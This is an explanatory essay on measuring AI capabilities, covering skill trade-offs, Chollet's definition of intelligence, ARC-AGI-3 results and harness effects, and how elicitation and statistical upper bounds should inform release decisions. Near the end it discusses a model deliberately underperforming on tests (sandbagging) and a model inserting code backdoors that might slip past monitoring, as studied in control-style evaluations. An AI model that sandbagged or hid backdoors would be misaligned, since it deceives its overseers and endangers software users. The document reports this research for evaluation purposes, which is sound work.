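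Learning to write good prose also seems to take little space. A thousand novels of 600,000 characters each contain about 600 million bits, less than 0.1% of the lower estimate for the Llama model, and a model shouldn't need to store them word for word to learn to write well. The few-parameter experiment, in which tiny changes to a model's weights could greatly raise its score, also suggests that a skill can take little space.

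This argument has gaps. Both estimates come from models much smaller than today's largest, and neither measured skills. Good writing also draws on broad knowledge of the world, which takes far more storage than a style. Storage limits are a more serious concern for a small model built for phones. For a model the size of GPT-5.2, whose parameter count OpenAI hasn't published, full storage is the least likely of the four causes.

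### Skills that rise together

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on very different tests too, which we wouldn't expect if skills always competed. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

However, skills can be correlated across models and still compete within a model of a given size. Take three invented models:

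| Model | Size | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 40 | 40 |
| B | Large, trained mostly on code | 80 | 60 |
| C | Large, trained mostly on prose | 60 | 80 |

Each skill averages 60, so the three models differ from the averages by (−20, −20), (20, 0) and (0, 20). The products of each model's two differences add up to 400, and the squared differences add up to 800 for each skill. The correlation is therefore 400/√(800 × 800) = 0.5. Coding and writing scores tend to rise together across the three models, but B scores 20 points higher than C in coding and 20 points lower in writing.

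Epoch AI warns about the same effect in its own data. Some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A high correlation may therefore mostly show that newer and larger models are better in general.

B and C don't prove that the skills compete, either. If somebody trained another model of the same size that scored (80, 80), B and C would turn out to have been incompletely trained. To show that the skills compete, researchers would have to hold size and computation fixed, vary the mix of training data, and find that no mix gives a high score on both.

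Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for patterns in benchmark scores beyond overall quality. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, and the second is the sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so Epoch interprets it as general capability. The second was of borderline statistical significance. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model acts as an agent, and negative weights to vision tests and the hardest mathematics problems. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it and GPT-5 lowest.

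The second component would have negative weights whether or not Claude models gave up other skills to become good agents. If every weight in the first component is positive, any component at right angles to it must mix positive and negative weights. For A, B and C, the first component is the sum of the two scores and the second is the difference between them, and this would still be so if a fourth model scored (80, 80). The analysis does show that one developer's models cluster at one end of the second component.

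Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce such data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives every skill, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and developers raise them together only because customers want them all. Epoch takes the cluster of Claude models as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic worked on agents and its models did not become outstanding at mathematics as a result. That would support Altman's explanation more than Friedman's. In a contingent world, a skill lags because developers haven't worked on it, not because work on another skill damaged it.

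Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, used a related method, factor analysis, on the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. Their model of the score of model i on task j is

pᵢⱼ = Σ_c θᵢ_c · λⱼ_c + εᵢⱼ

where θᵢ_c is the model's level on hidden skill c, λⱼ_c is the task's "loading" (how strongly the task depends on that skill), and εᵢⱼ is whatever is peculiar to that model and task. They found eight such skills, including understanding long documents, knowledge of specialized fields, and precision. The result was fairly stable. When they left out a random 30% of the models, all eight factors reappeared with little change.

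A few loadings were negative. The precision factor, for example, had a loading of 0.78 for a summarization task and −0.29 for a test of social bias. Maimon and colleagues take negative loadings to mean that doing well on one group of tasks often goes with doing worse on another. But the effect is small. The square of a loading gives the share of a task's variation that a factor accounts for. Precision therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation on the bias test, while another factor, with a loading of 0.73, accounts for about 53%.

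The analysis can't establish whether the eight skills help or hinder one another, because the method assumes that they are uncorrelated. It also pools models of very different sizes. Even the number of skills is uncertain. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that one earlier analysis of language models found three factors and another found only one, and attributes the conflict partly to the choice of tests.

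Two models can have almost the same overall rating but very different skill profiles. Maimon and colleagues give the example of two models that Arena's voters rated at 1322 and 1316 but whose scores on the eight skills differed considerably. A model could therefore gain one skill and lose another while its overall score stayed the same, and a buyer who looked only at that score would miss the change.

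### What remains after a trade

Some people say that a model that gives up one skill to gain another can keep the capacity for the first. This could mean that the model still has the first skill in latent form, or only that it could learn that skill again.

There is good evidence that a model can retain a skill it no longer shows. Invented facts that a model seemed to have forgotten came back without further training on them, and averaging the weights from before and after alignment training recovered much of the ability lost in that training. Most of this evidence concerns short answers that a program can score. It is reasonable to guess that a model's skill at writing prose can also survive training on code in this way, but that still needs testing.

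The weaker claim, that the model could learn the skill again, is easier to accept because the network still has the same size and structure. But it isn't very useful without an estimate of how much training the model would need and how much that training would weaken its other skills. If restoring the model's skill at prose took as much work as teaching it the first time, few people would describe the skill as merely traded.

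The recovery in OpenAI's later models shows that OpenAI could train a model that was good at both, but it supports neither claim about GPT-5.2, because GPT-5.6 Sol has different weights and may have been trained quite differently. GPT-5.2 may never have had GPT-4.5's skill. OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 as its largest chat model at the time and hasn't said that GPT-5.2 descends from it. If GPT-5.2 doesn't, the two models differ in the way that B and C do, and neither gave up one skill for another.

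If OpenAI kept copies of GPT-5.2 from different stages of its training, it could test whether the model got worse at writing as it got better at reasoning and code. Professional writers could compare prose from before and after the reasoning and code training, without being told which was which. If the earlier copies wrote no better, the model didn't give up writing skill. If they did write better, OpenAI could try to get the final model to write as well as they did, first with prompts and then by fine-tuning it on a few hundred examples, and check each time whether its coding got worse.

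## Is the ability to learn a better measure than the skills already learned?

Whether GPT-5.2 could relearn to write well depends on its capacity to learn, which a test of its present skill can't measure. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that a test of intelligence should measure learning.

Chollet objects to judging a system by its skill at a task, because developers who know the task in advance can produce that skill by building knowledge of the task into the system or training it on as much data as they like. A pocket calculator multiplies perfectly because its engineers built the method in. A network that had memorized all 81 million products of two four-digit numbers would do just as well within that range, but neither system could learn a card game.

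Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a small network that seems to have gained its skill through training on the task itself, with little computing. Cognizant trained it only on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark that Chollet published with his paper. Each puzzle illustrates a rule with a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid. With two tries per puzzle, the network solved about 76% of the public evaluation set after a little over four hours on one graphics chip.

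Cognizant designed the network around two-dimensional grids and never trained it on anything else, which suggests that its skill was narrow. Its drop to about 17% on the harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 is weaker evidence, because Reflection's Beam 1.0 had a similar drop. *Results*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, shows Beam 1.0 falling from 74% to 23.5%.

### Chollet's definition

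Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. One of the four quantities in his definition is scope, the set of tasks used to compare systems. Each task has a value that reflects how much people care about it. He thinks every comparison needs a scope because no system is good at all possible tasks. People, for instance, are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but bad at finding the longest one.

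He measures the other three quantities in terms of information. Let H(S) be the length of the shortest program that does a task well enough. Then:

- Priors, P, are the share of that program that the system already has at the start.
- Experience, E, is the relevant and new information that the system receives while it practises, divided by H(S).
- Generalization difficulty, G, is the share of the program that would still be missing if one had both the starting system and the simplest program that handles the practice examples perfectly. It is zero if the test only repeats the practice.

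In simplified form,

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × G / (P + E)]

The full formula also averages over the courses of practice a system might go through. Courses that don't lead to the required skill add nothing to the score, so a system that learns a task only some of the time scores lower.

Suppose three systems learn an unfamiliar board game, and all end up with a skill of 0.9. An ordinary test can't separate them. With a value of 1 for the game, Chollet's formula gives:

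| System | P | E | G | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| System with built-in strategy | 0.7 | 0.2 | at most 0.3 | at most 0.30 |

The slow learner played the same practice games as the quick one but had to repeat them. Information it failed to absorb the first time counts as new when repeated, which raises E. The system with built-in strategy needed the least practice but scores worst. Its built-in knowledge raises P and limits G, because a system that starts with 70% of the solution has at most 30% left to work out.

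Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, since there is no general way to find the shortest program for a task. Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, by how much experience each one needs to reach the same level of skill on the same tasks. He doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it.

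Language models make it hard to say which information counts as priors. In one of Chollet's examples, the intelligent system is a network together with its training algorithm, and the trained network is only a product of that system, so pretraining counts as experience. But a trained language model can also learn a new task from its prompt. In a test of that kind of learning, the trained model is the starting system, and everything it absorbed in pretraining is part of its priors. Either way, the denominator includes whatever part of that information is relevant to the task, but nobody knows how large that part is for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

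### How ARC-AGI-3 tests learning

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 gave every test-taker the same few examples of each rule but didn't control for experience with similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that a developer can have a model invent puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on millions of them. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. While reasoning about one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

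Chollet suggested in 2019 that a more direct test would be interactive and measure how much feedback a system needs before it can do a task reliably. ARC-AGI-3 works much like this. It consists of 135 small video games on a 64 × 64 grid. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things.

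The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and anything close to an existing game. Players should need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. Only 25 of the games are public, and the private ones are harder and deliberately different. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two completed the first time they saw them.

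The score for each level compares the number of actions the AI took, a, with a human baseline, h, which is roughly the median among the people who completed the level:

score = (h / a)²

The foundation caps the score for each level slightly above the human level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on the level, and the official test stops any model that reaches five times the human count. Reasoning doesn't count as an action. Later levels carry more weight, and the final score is an average over games.

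A model could therefore score 30% by playing 30% of the games as efficiently as the human baseline, or by completing all of them with about 1.8 times as many actions, so the score isn't the share of games won. A typical person wouldn't score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

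### From half a percent to saturation

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% under the scoring rules in the paper's April revision. Under the launch rules, the best score was 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize had time to test it at only one reasoning setting, so its best possible score may have been higher.

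ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two September scores for the model, one from each of two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress the history when it gets too long.

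| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Other models have since reached the top of the scale. ARC Prize lists November scores of 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. The benchmark can no longer rank the best models, but it still separates them from smaller ones. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 that month but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness each model used might explain part of the gap.

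### What the harness does to learning

In most tests, the harness affects how well a model can use an ability, but in a test of learning it can also affect whether the model learns anything. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in July, it found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

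The Astra table fits this explanation. With the Standard harness, the score depended heavily on how much the model reasoned before each move, though low effort did worse than none, but with the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

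Chollet's definition treats a system's internal state, and the rule for updating it after feedback, as parts of the system. A harness that erases the model's reasoning after each move changes that rule, so by that definition the two figures come from harnesses that test different learners with the same weights.

The adapter probably didn't supply the answers, because its memory features are general and Astra's results with it were high across the whole semi-private set. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as accepting settings like the adapter's if they weren't developed for the benchmark and are available to everyone who uses the company's interface. Other harnesses have supplied answers, but the strategies people put into them help only where they fit. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness Duke University researchers built around three public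 games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but left it at 0% on a different one.

99.9% is the better estimate of how well Astra can learn these games when it can remember what it has worked out. The 62.7% score also depends on how well it takes notes to use after its earlier reasoning is discarded. That score matters to someone whose software discards the reasoning, and it is fairer for comparing companies. ARC Prize also thinks a future general intelligence should manage with the minimal interface.

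### Knowledge that a model brings to the game

ARC Prize found that Astra, with the adapter and maximum reasoning, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, said the model had improved in how efficiently it learns as well as in what it can solve.

The foundation's earlier report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), treats action efficiency and learning efficiency as the same thing. They are the same only if players start with the same knowledge. Suppose one player explores a level for 40 actions to discover the rules and then needs 20 to finish, while another recognizes the rules at once and finishes in 20. The second player gets a higher score despite learning less from the game.

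There is some evidence that Claude Opus 5 was trained on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public, and it scored nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and only tied with two other models. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it can't have learned them by playing. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

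To guard against such shortcuts, the foundation checked new games against its earlier ones and treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. But it couldn't compare its games with whatever practice games the AI companies had generated.

*ARC-AGI-3* also estimates the fewest actions a player would need to finish a game if they already knew the rules. The gap between this minimum and a player's actual count on a first attempt is roughly the number of actions used to learn the game. If a model repeatedly finished unfamiliar games close to the minimum, that would suggest it already knew most of the rules. Counts well above the minimum but below the human baseline would be better evidence of fast learning.

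Other skills can also affect the score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* claims that the games isolate abstract reasoning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, governs performance, since models receive each picture as a grid of numbers. ARC Prize takes the Duke result as clear evidence that perception isn't what limits models, but the evidence is weaker than that because the harness let the model run code to extract information from earlier frames, which may have helped it perceive them. Astra's results are more convincing because it reached 99.9% without such tools. Reading the grids can't have been much of an obstacle for that model, though it may have been for earlier ones.

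### The two students

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever made the case for learning capacity by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thought AI models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

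This would explain why models can do so well on tests and still make strange mistakes at work. Sutskever gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. The example is weak evidence, because a model that is merely unreliable could make the same mistake. The story of the students also leaves out prior knowledge. If the student with 100 hours of practice had already spent years on mathematics, the two students may differ more in what they knew beforehand than in how fast they learn.

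Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a version of the opposing view on the same podcast in February 2026. He suggested that broad training and what a model can learn from its prompt might be enough, even if models never learn on the job as people do. A student with 10,000 hours of practice in every field would seldom need to learn anything quickly.

Astra's results support this reply, whether it learned the games quickly or already knew most of what it needed. It handled unfamiliar games more efficiently than most of the people tested, using only its training and its record of the game so far. Breadth has not covered everything, though. Opus 5 had trouble with an unfamiliar combination of rules, and the success rates of OpenAI's research agents varied widely between types of work.

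The games are also short. People spent a median of 7.4 minutes on an attempt, while a new employee may spend months learning how a company works. Some models can accept a prompt of a million tokens, which is about 750,000 words, or roughly 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. That is plenty for a game or a small project, but much less than a year of experience in a job. So the distinction between skill and learning capacity matters more for work that depends on knowledge built up over a long time than for brief, self-contained tasks.

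### When the ability to learn declines

A network can also perform well on what it has learned but become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature*, that a neural network can become worse at learning as it is trained on new tasks. They trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs, then trained it on another pair, and continued for thousands of pairs. They tested the network on each pair right after training it on that pair, so forgetting could not affect the result. In one series, accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear classifier achieves. They chose the pairs at random, so the later ones were no harder on average.

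Over time, more of the network's units stopped responding to any input, and its weights grew larger. Continually resetting a small number of little-used units to random values prevented most of the decline in its ability to learn. This suggests that the network had lost some of the variety it started with, and that this variety had helped it learn.

Language models may have a related problem. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, taken from different stages of pretraining. After the same instruction training, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, even though the extra pretraining had improved the base model. They found that longer pretraining makes a model's weights more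 sensitive, so the same change to them does more damage. Part of the decline may therefore come from forgetting during fine-tuning rather than from slower learning.

Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on how developers run pretraining as well as on how long it lasts. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that models gained more from fine-tuning if they had been pretrained with a stronger penalty on large weights. Developers also usually make smaller and smaller changes to the weights towards the end of pretraining. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and found that those trained without this reduction did better after fine-tuning, though they could look worse as base models. In both studies, a tester who picked the base model with the higher score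 could end up with the worse model after fine-tuning.

### Separating learning from what has been learned

These experiments can isolate a change in learning capacity better than ARC-AGI-3 can, because they compare versions of one system under the same training. In the photograph experiment, the network's accuracy fell even though earlier pairs could have taught it something useful about later ones, so a lack of relevant knowledge can't explain the fall. An improvement is harder to interpret, because a model that learns a new game faster than its predecessor may be a better learner or may have seen more similar games.

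Chollet distinguishes knowledge about the world, which a test should control for, from built-in strategies for learning, which he considers part of intelligence. He concedes that the boundary is subjective, because knowledge also makes learning easier. Someone who has played many puzzle games knows to press each key once, see what moves and look for what changes at the edge of the screen. This skill is learned, but it is also a large part of why that person learns the next game quickly.

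A test can measure how much practice a system with a given history and memory needs to reach a given level on a given kind of task, but it can't measure learning capacity entirely apart from what the system has already learned. Outsiders don't know Astra's history. A developer could control for history by training two copies of a model identically, except that only one practises on invented games, and then testing both on new games from familiar and unfamiliar genres. The model would have become a better learner if the practice helped about as much with the unfamiliar genres as with the familiar ones, but would only have gained skill in the familiar genres if the practice helped with those alone.

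## Which measure should a decision about a model rest on?

Few people who have to judge a model can train a second copy for comparison. They have to decide whether to release or rely on the model they have, or predict what people will do with it next year. Each of these needs a different measure, even for the same task.

Suppose a company has built a model that finds security flaws in software. A program's owner can use such a finding to repair the flaw, and an attacker can use it to break in. The company's testers collect 100 programs, each with one serious flaw that they already know about, and count how many flaws the model finds:

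| Conditions | Flaws found out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One attempt per program, with the product's usual settings | 12 |
| A better harness and a day of fine-tuning on similar programs | 35 |
| The best prompts, tools and fine-tuning the testers can devise, with 50 attempts per program | 60 |

### Three decisions about one model

To decide whether to give the public unrestricted access, the company needs an upper bound, a score that no user could get the model to exceed. The score of 12 is almost irrelevant, because an attacker doesn't have to keep the usual settings or stop after one attempt. The score of 60 is much more useful, but it is only the highest these testers achieved, and someone else may do better. If the company thinks a score of 70 would be too dangerous, 60 isn't low enough to be reassuring.

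A bank wants to run the model once on each of its own programs, with the usual settings. Of the three scores, 12% is the closest to the typical rate it would get in those conditions. But the test used only 100 programs, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 20%, and the bank's programs may be older or longer than the ones tested. The bank would learn more by trying the model on a sample of its own code with known flaws. It should also count false alarms, since a model that reports 50 flaws to find 12 real ones gives the staff 38 useless reports to check.

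An insurer setting next year's price for cover against break-ins needs to forecast what attackers could soon achieve with modest effort, since they will probably have better tools by then. The score of 35 is a reasonable first guess. The insurer could improve on it by checking how long users of earlier models took to match what testers had achieved with a better harness and light training. If they took only three months, 35 is probably too low for most of the year.

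A bank that relied on the score of 60 would expect five times as many repairs as it would get, while a company that relied on the score of 12 would underestimate a skilled attacker by a factor of five.

### From "did not" to "cannot"

The company's testers also have the model try to break into a well-defended test network, and it fails in all ten runs. They may want to conclude that it can't do it. But if the model succeeds on a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. The usual upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

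(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, because a model with a higher rate would fail ten times in a row less than one time in twenty.

For n failures in a row, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Statisticians often approximate this as 3/n, the "rule of three". The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and it is accurate once n is more than about 30.

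| Failures in a row | Upper bound on the success rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

Even a 1% success rate per attempt can be too high if an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. At that rate, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of breaking in. So the testers have to make far more attempts than the attacker. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with ten attempts has at most a 5% chance of breaking in, they would have to show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.51%, which takes 584 failures in a row.

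The bound also depends on what the testers repeat. Ten runs against one network give a bound for that network alone. If the testers instead run the model once against each of ten networks, they get a bound on its average rate for networks of that kind, but the model might still break into a few such networks every time.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation accounts only for bad luck in the runs, and a low bound can be wrong for other reasons, such as weak elicitation. If the harness lacks a tool that the attack requires, every run will fail, and going from ten runs to a thousand will lower the bound to 0.3% without making the model any less dangerous. Careful developers make this kind of mistake too. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its safety evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or choosing the best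 of several answers. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

Another reason is that the test task may differ from the real harm. Redwood Research breaks an evaluation of a dangerous ability into four steps. The developer specifies a measure of harm, builds a substitute task that resembles the harmful one, gets the best performance it can on the substitute, and then extrapolates to the real harm. The 26% bound belongs to the third step. Extrapolating from a test network to a real bank's network requires judgement, and the estimate could be too high or too low, because a real network may have alert defenders but also software that has been neglected for years.

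A bound can also go out of date, because the ten failures occurred without the better harnesses and training methods that may appear later.

### What people could extract, and what the model might do

Redwood distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most that a person could get out of a model by prompting it, building tools around it or fine-tuning it. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates the most harm the model might do by itself if something in real use triggers behaviour that the tests did not.

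When the concern is misuse by people, the result is an upper bound only if the testers are at least as good as the attackers. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who outnumber the likely lone terrorists and are probably more skilled. New research doesn't necessarily give the terrorists an advantage, because the contractors can read the same papers. For the flaw-finding model, though, some attackers work for governments and may be better than any team the company can hire. The company should therefore state which attackers it has in mind when it treats 60 as an upper bound.

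The model itself may be the danger, even without an attacker. Suppose the company also lets the model edit the company's code and fears that it will insert a backdoor, a hidden way into the software. If the model handles 100,000 requests a day, 300 test runs without a backdoor are still consistent with a rate of up to 1%, or 1,000 backdoors a day. More ordinary runs would lower that upper limit only slowly. Redwood's approach replaces the model in the test with a stand-in that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly could. In its example, a team prompts models to insert backdoors in realistic programming tasks while the usual monitoring is running, then uses the results to estimate how many backdoors might get past the monitoring in actual use.

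A model may do worse in these tests than in real use for fairly ordinary reasons, such as a trained reluctance to do anything harmful or a habit of imitating what a person would write. It might also underperform deliberately. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by AISI, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) restored full performance in models they had built to underperform, but they caution that this might be harder in models that developed the behaviour in other ways.

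### What rules and company frameworks require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the most detailed duty. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the Code must use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods". These should minimize underestimation of the model's capabilities and match both the abilities of likely misusers and how the developer expects people to use the model. Such methods include more computation at test time, tools, harnesses, fine-tuning and better prompts.

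Signing the Code is voluntary, but METR explains that a company that doesn't follow it must show the Commission that it complies with the underlying law by other adequate means. The Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

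The large developers also have their own frameworks. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in its tests. The aim is to assess both the model alone and the systems that people are likely to build with it, which is close to what the insurer needs. Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below the levels it considers dangerous, so that a model should trigger a warning before it can reach one of them between full assessments.

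In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI regards "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a lower bound, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. By that standard, the company's estimate of the danger should start from the score of 60. OpenAI plans to run cheap tests often and thorough ones occasionally, which should help it notice when an earlier result is out of date.

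Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the least specific. Anthropic promises to "put significant effort into investigating" the case that its models are dangerous, for example through evaluations, but names no elicitation methods. The policy's first version, from 2023, specified 1% of computing power for elicitation and a sixfold buffer below the danger threshold. In 2024 Anthropic replaced these figures with a general duty to match the effort it expected from adversaries. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Anthropic's full evaluations that year still included elicitation under attacker scenarios.

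Anthropic made the 2024 change because new research can make specific methods obsolete. That is fair, because a fixed list of methods from 2023 would miss much of what raises scores today. But an outsider could in principle check whether a company had spent 1% of its computing power on elicitation, while it is much harder to check whether an effort was significant. Outside review could partly make up for this difficulty. Anthropic intends to make such review regular practice, but its policy requires it only if the company's trustees ask, or if a risk report covers a very capable model and leaves out important information.

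Other companies' policies vary even more. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on elicitation in 7 company policies and on accountability in 12.

OpenAI's decision about its model Astra is an example of acting on an upper bound. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. It did not claim to have shown this. Waiting for proof would have meant treating an ability that had not yet been shown as one Astra lacked.

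### Every score assumes a theory

All these duties take for granted that a score measures an ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is only evidence from which testers infer an ability, and that the inference depends on a theory of what the ability is. They compare four such theories:

- An ability is the average score over all questions, each of which counts equally.
- An ability is a hidden level that determines the chance of success on questions of different difficulty, as in psychological testing.
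- An ability is a set of separate skills. A model with every skill that a question needs answers correctly unless it slips, and a model that lacks one can only guess. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 needs both addition and subtraction.
- An ability is a network of skills in which some depend on others.

Jo and Wilson applied all four to the same results. They tested seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on eight language and reasoning tasks, with each question in several wordings. The average and the hidden-level theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model was equally accurate on tasks about word categories and sarcasm, and its estimated ability under the hidden-level theory was lower on sarcasm because those questions were easier.

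The two skill theories gave different explanations for why models did badly at recommending films. The theory of separate skills could explain the failures only as poor social reasoning. The network theory also included world knowledge as a skill, so it could explain many of the failures as missing knowledge, and the models scored markedly higher on social reasoning under it. Jo and Wilson chose the lists of skills themselves and don't claim to know which theory is right. Someone choosing between models would often have made the same decision under either of the first two theories, but a developer who wanted to fix the film recommendations would have taught the models different things depending on which skill theory it believed.

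Jo and Wilson also write a score φ as a sum of several parts:

φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε

Here θ is the ability, and the next three terms are shifts caused by the wording x, the settings h (such as the randomness of sampling) and the context c. Only ε is chance error. Repeating a test under the same conditions averages out ε but does not change the three shifts, so the zero-success bound can be very low and still be wrong.

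### What a report should state

Jo and Wilson propose that testers publish an "Evaluation Card" with every result. It has four parts: what a higher score means, whether the tasks depend on distinct skills, which conditions the testers varied and which they held fixed, and whether the conclusion survives under another plausible theory. The card is good at exposing assumptions, but a reader with a decision to make also needs to know how hard the testers tried and when. Carro and colleagues list further elements, including the purpose of the evaluation, the judge and the baseline. Putting these together, a useful report would state:

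- the decision that the score should inform, and whether the score is an upper bound, a typical rate or a forecast
- the theory of ability behind it, and whether another theory would change the conclusion
- the exact model and harness, with the settings, tools and budget
- the elicitation methods the testers tried, how long they spent, and which known methods they left out
- how the testers chose the tasks, and how these differ from the real ones
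- the numbers of tasks, runs, successes and discarded outputs, with a confidence interval
- who or what judged the answers (Carro and colleagues advise against an AI judge from the same family as the tested model, because it may prefer answers like its own)
- a baseline, such as what people achieve with the same tools but without the model
- the date, and the changes that would call for a new test.

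For the defended network, the company would then write that its model failed in all ten runs against one network, with a stated budget and set of tools, and that this is compatible with a success rate of up to 26% under those conditions. It would not write that the model "cannot break into defended networks".

### Does maximal elicitation exaggerate the risk?

One objection is that hardly anyone uses a model as the testers do. Most customers will never fine-tune the flaw-finding model or run it 50 times on one program. If the company restricts the model because of the score of 60, the bank loses a useful tool over something its staff would never do. Jo and Wilson discuss a related view, that a benchmark should above all predict real outcomes such as incidents and user satisfaction. They agree that prediction matters but think a benchmark also needs a clear account of what its score measures.

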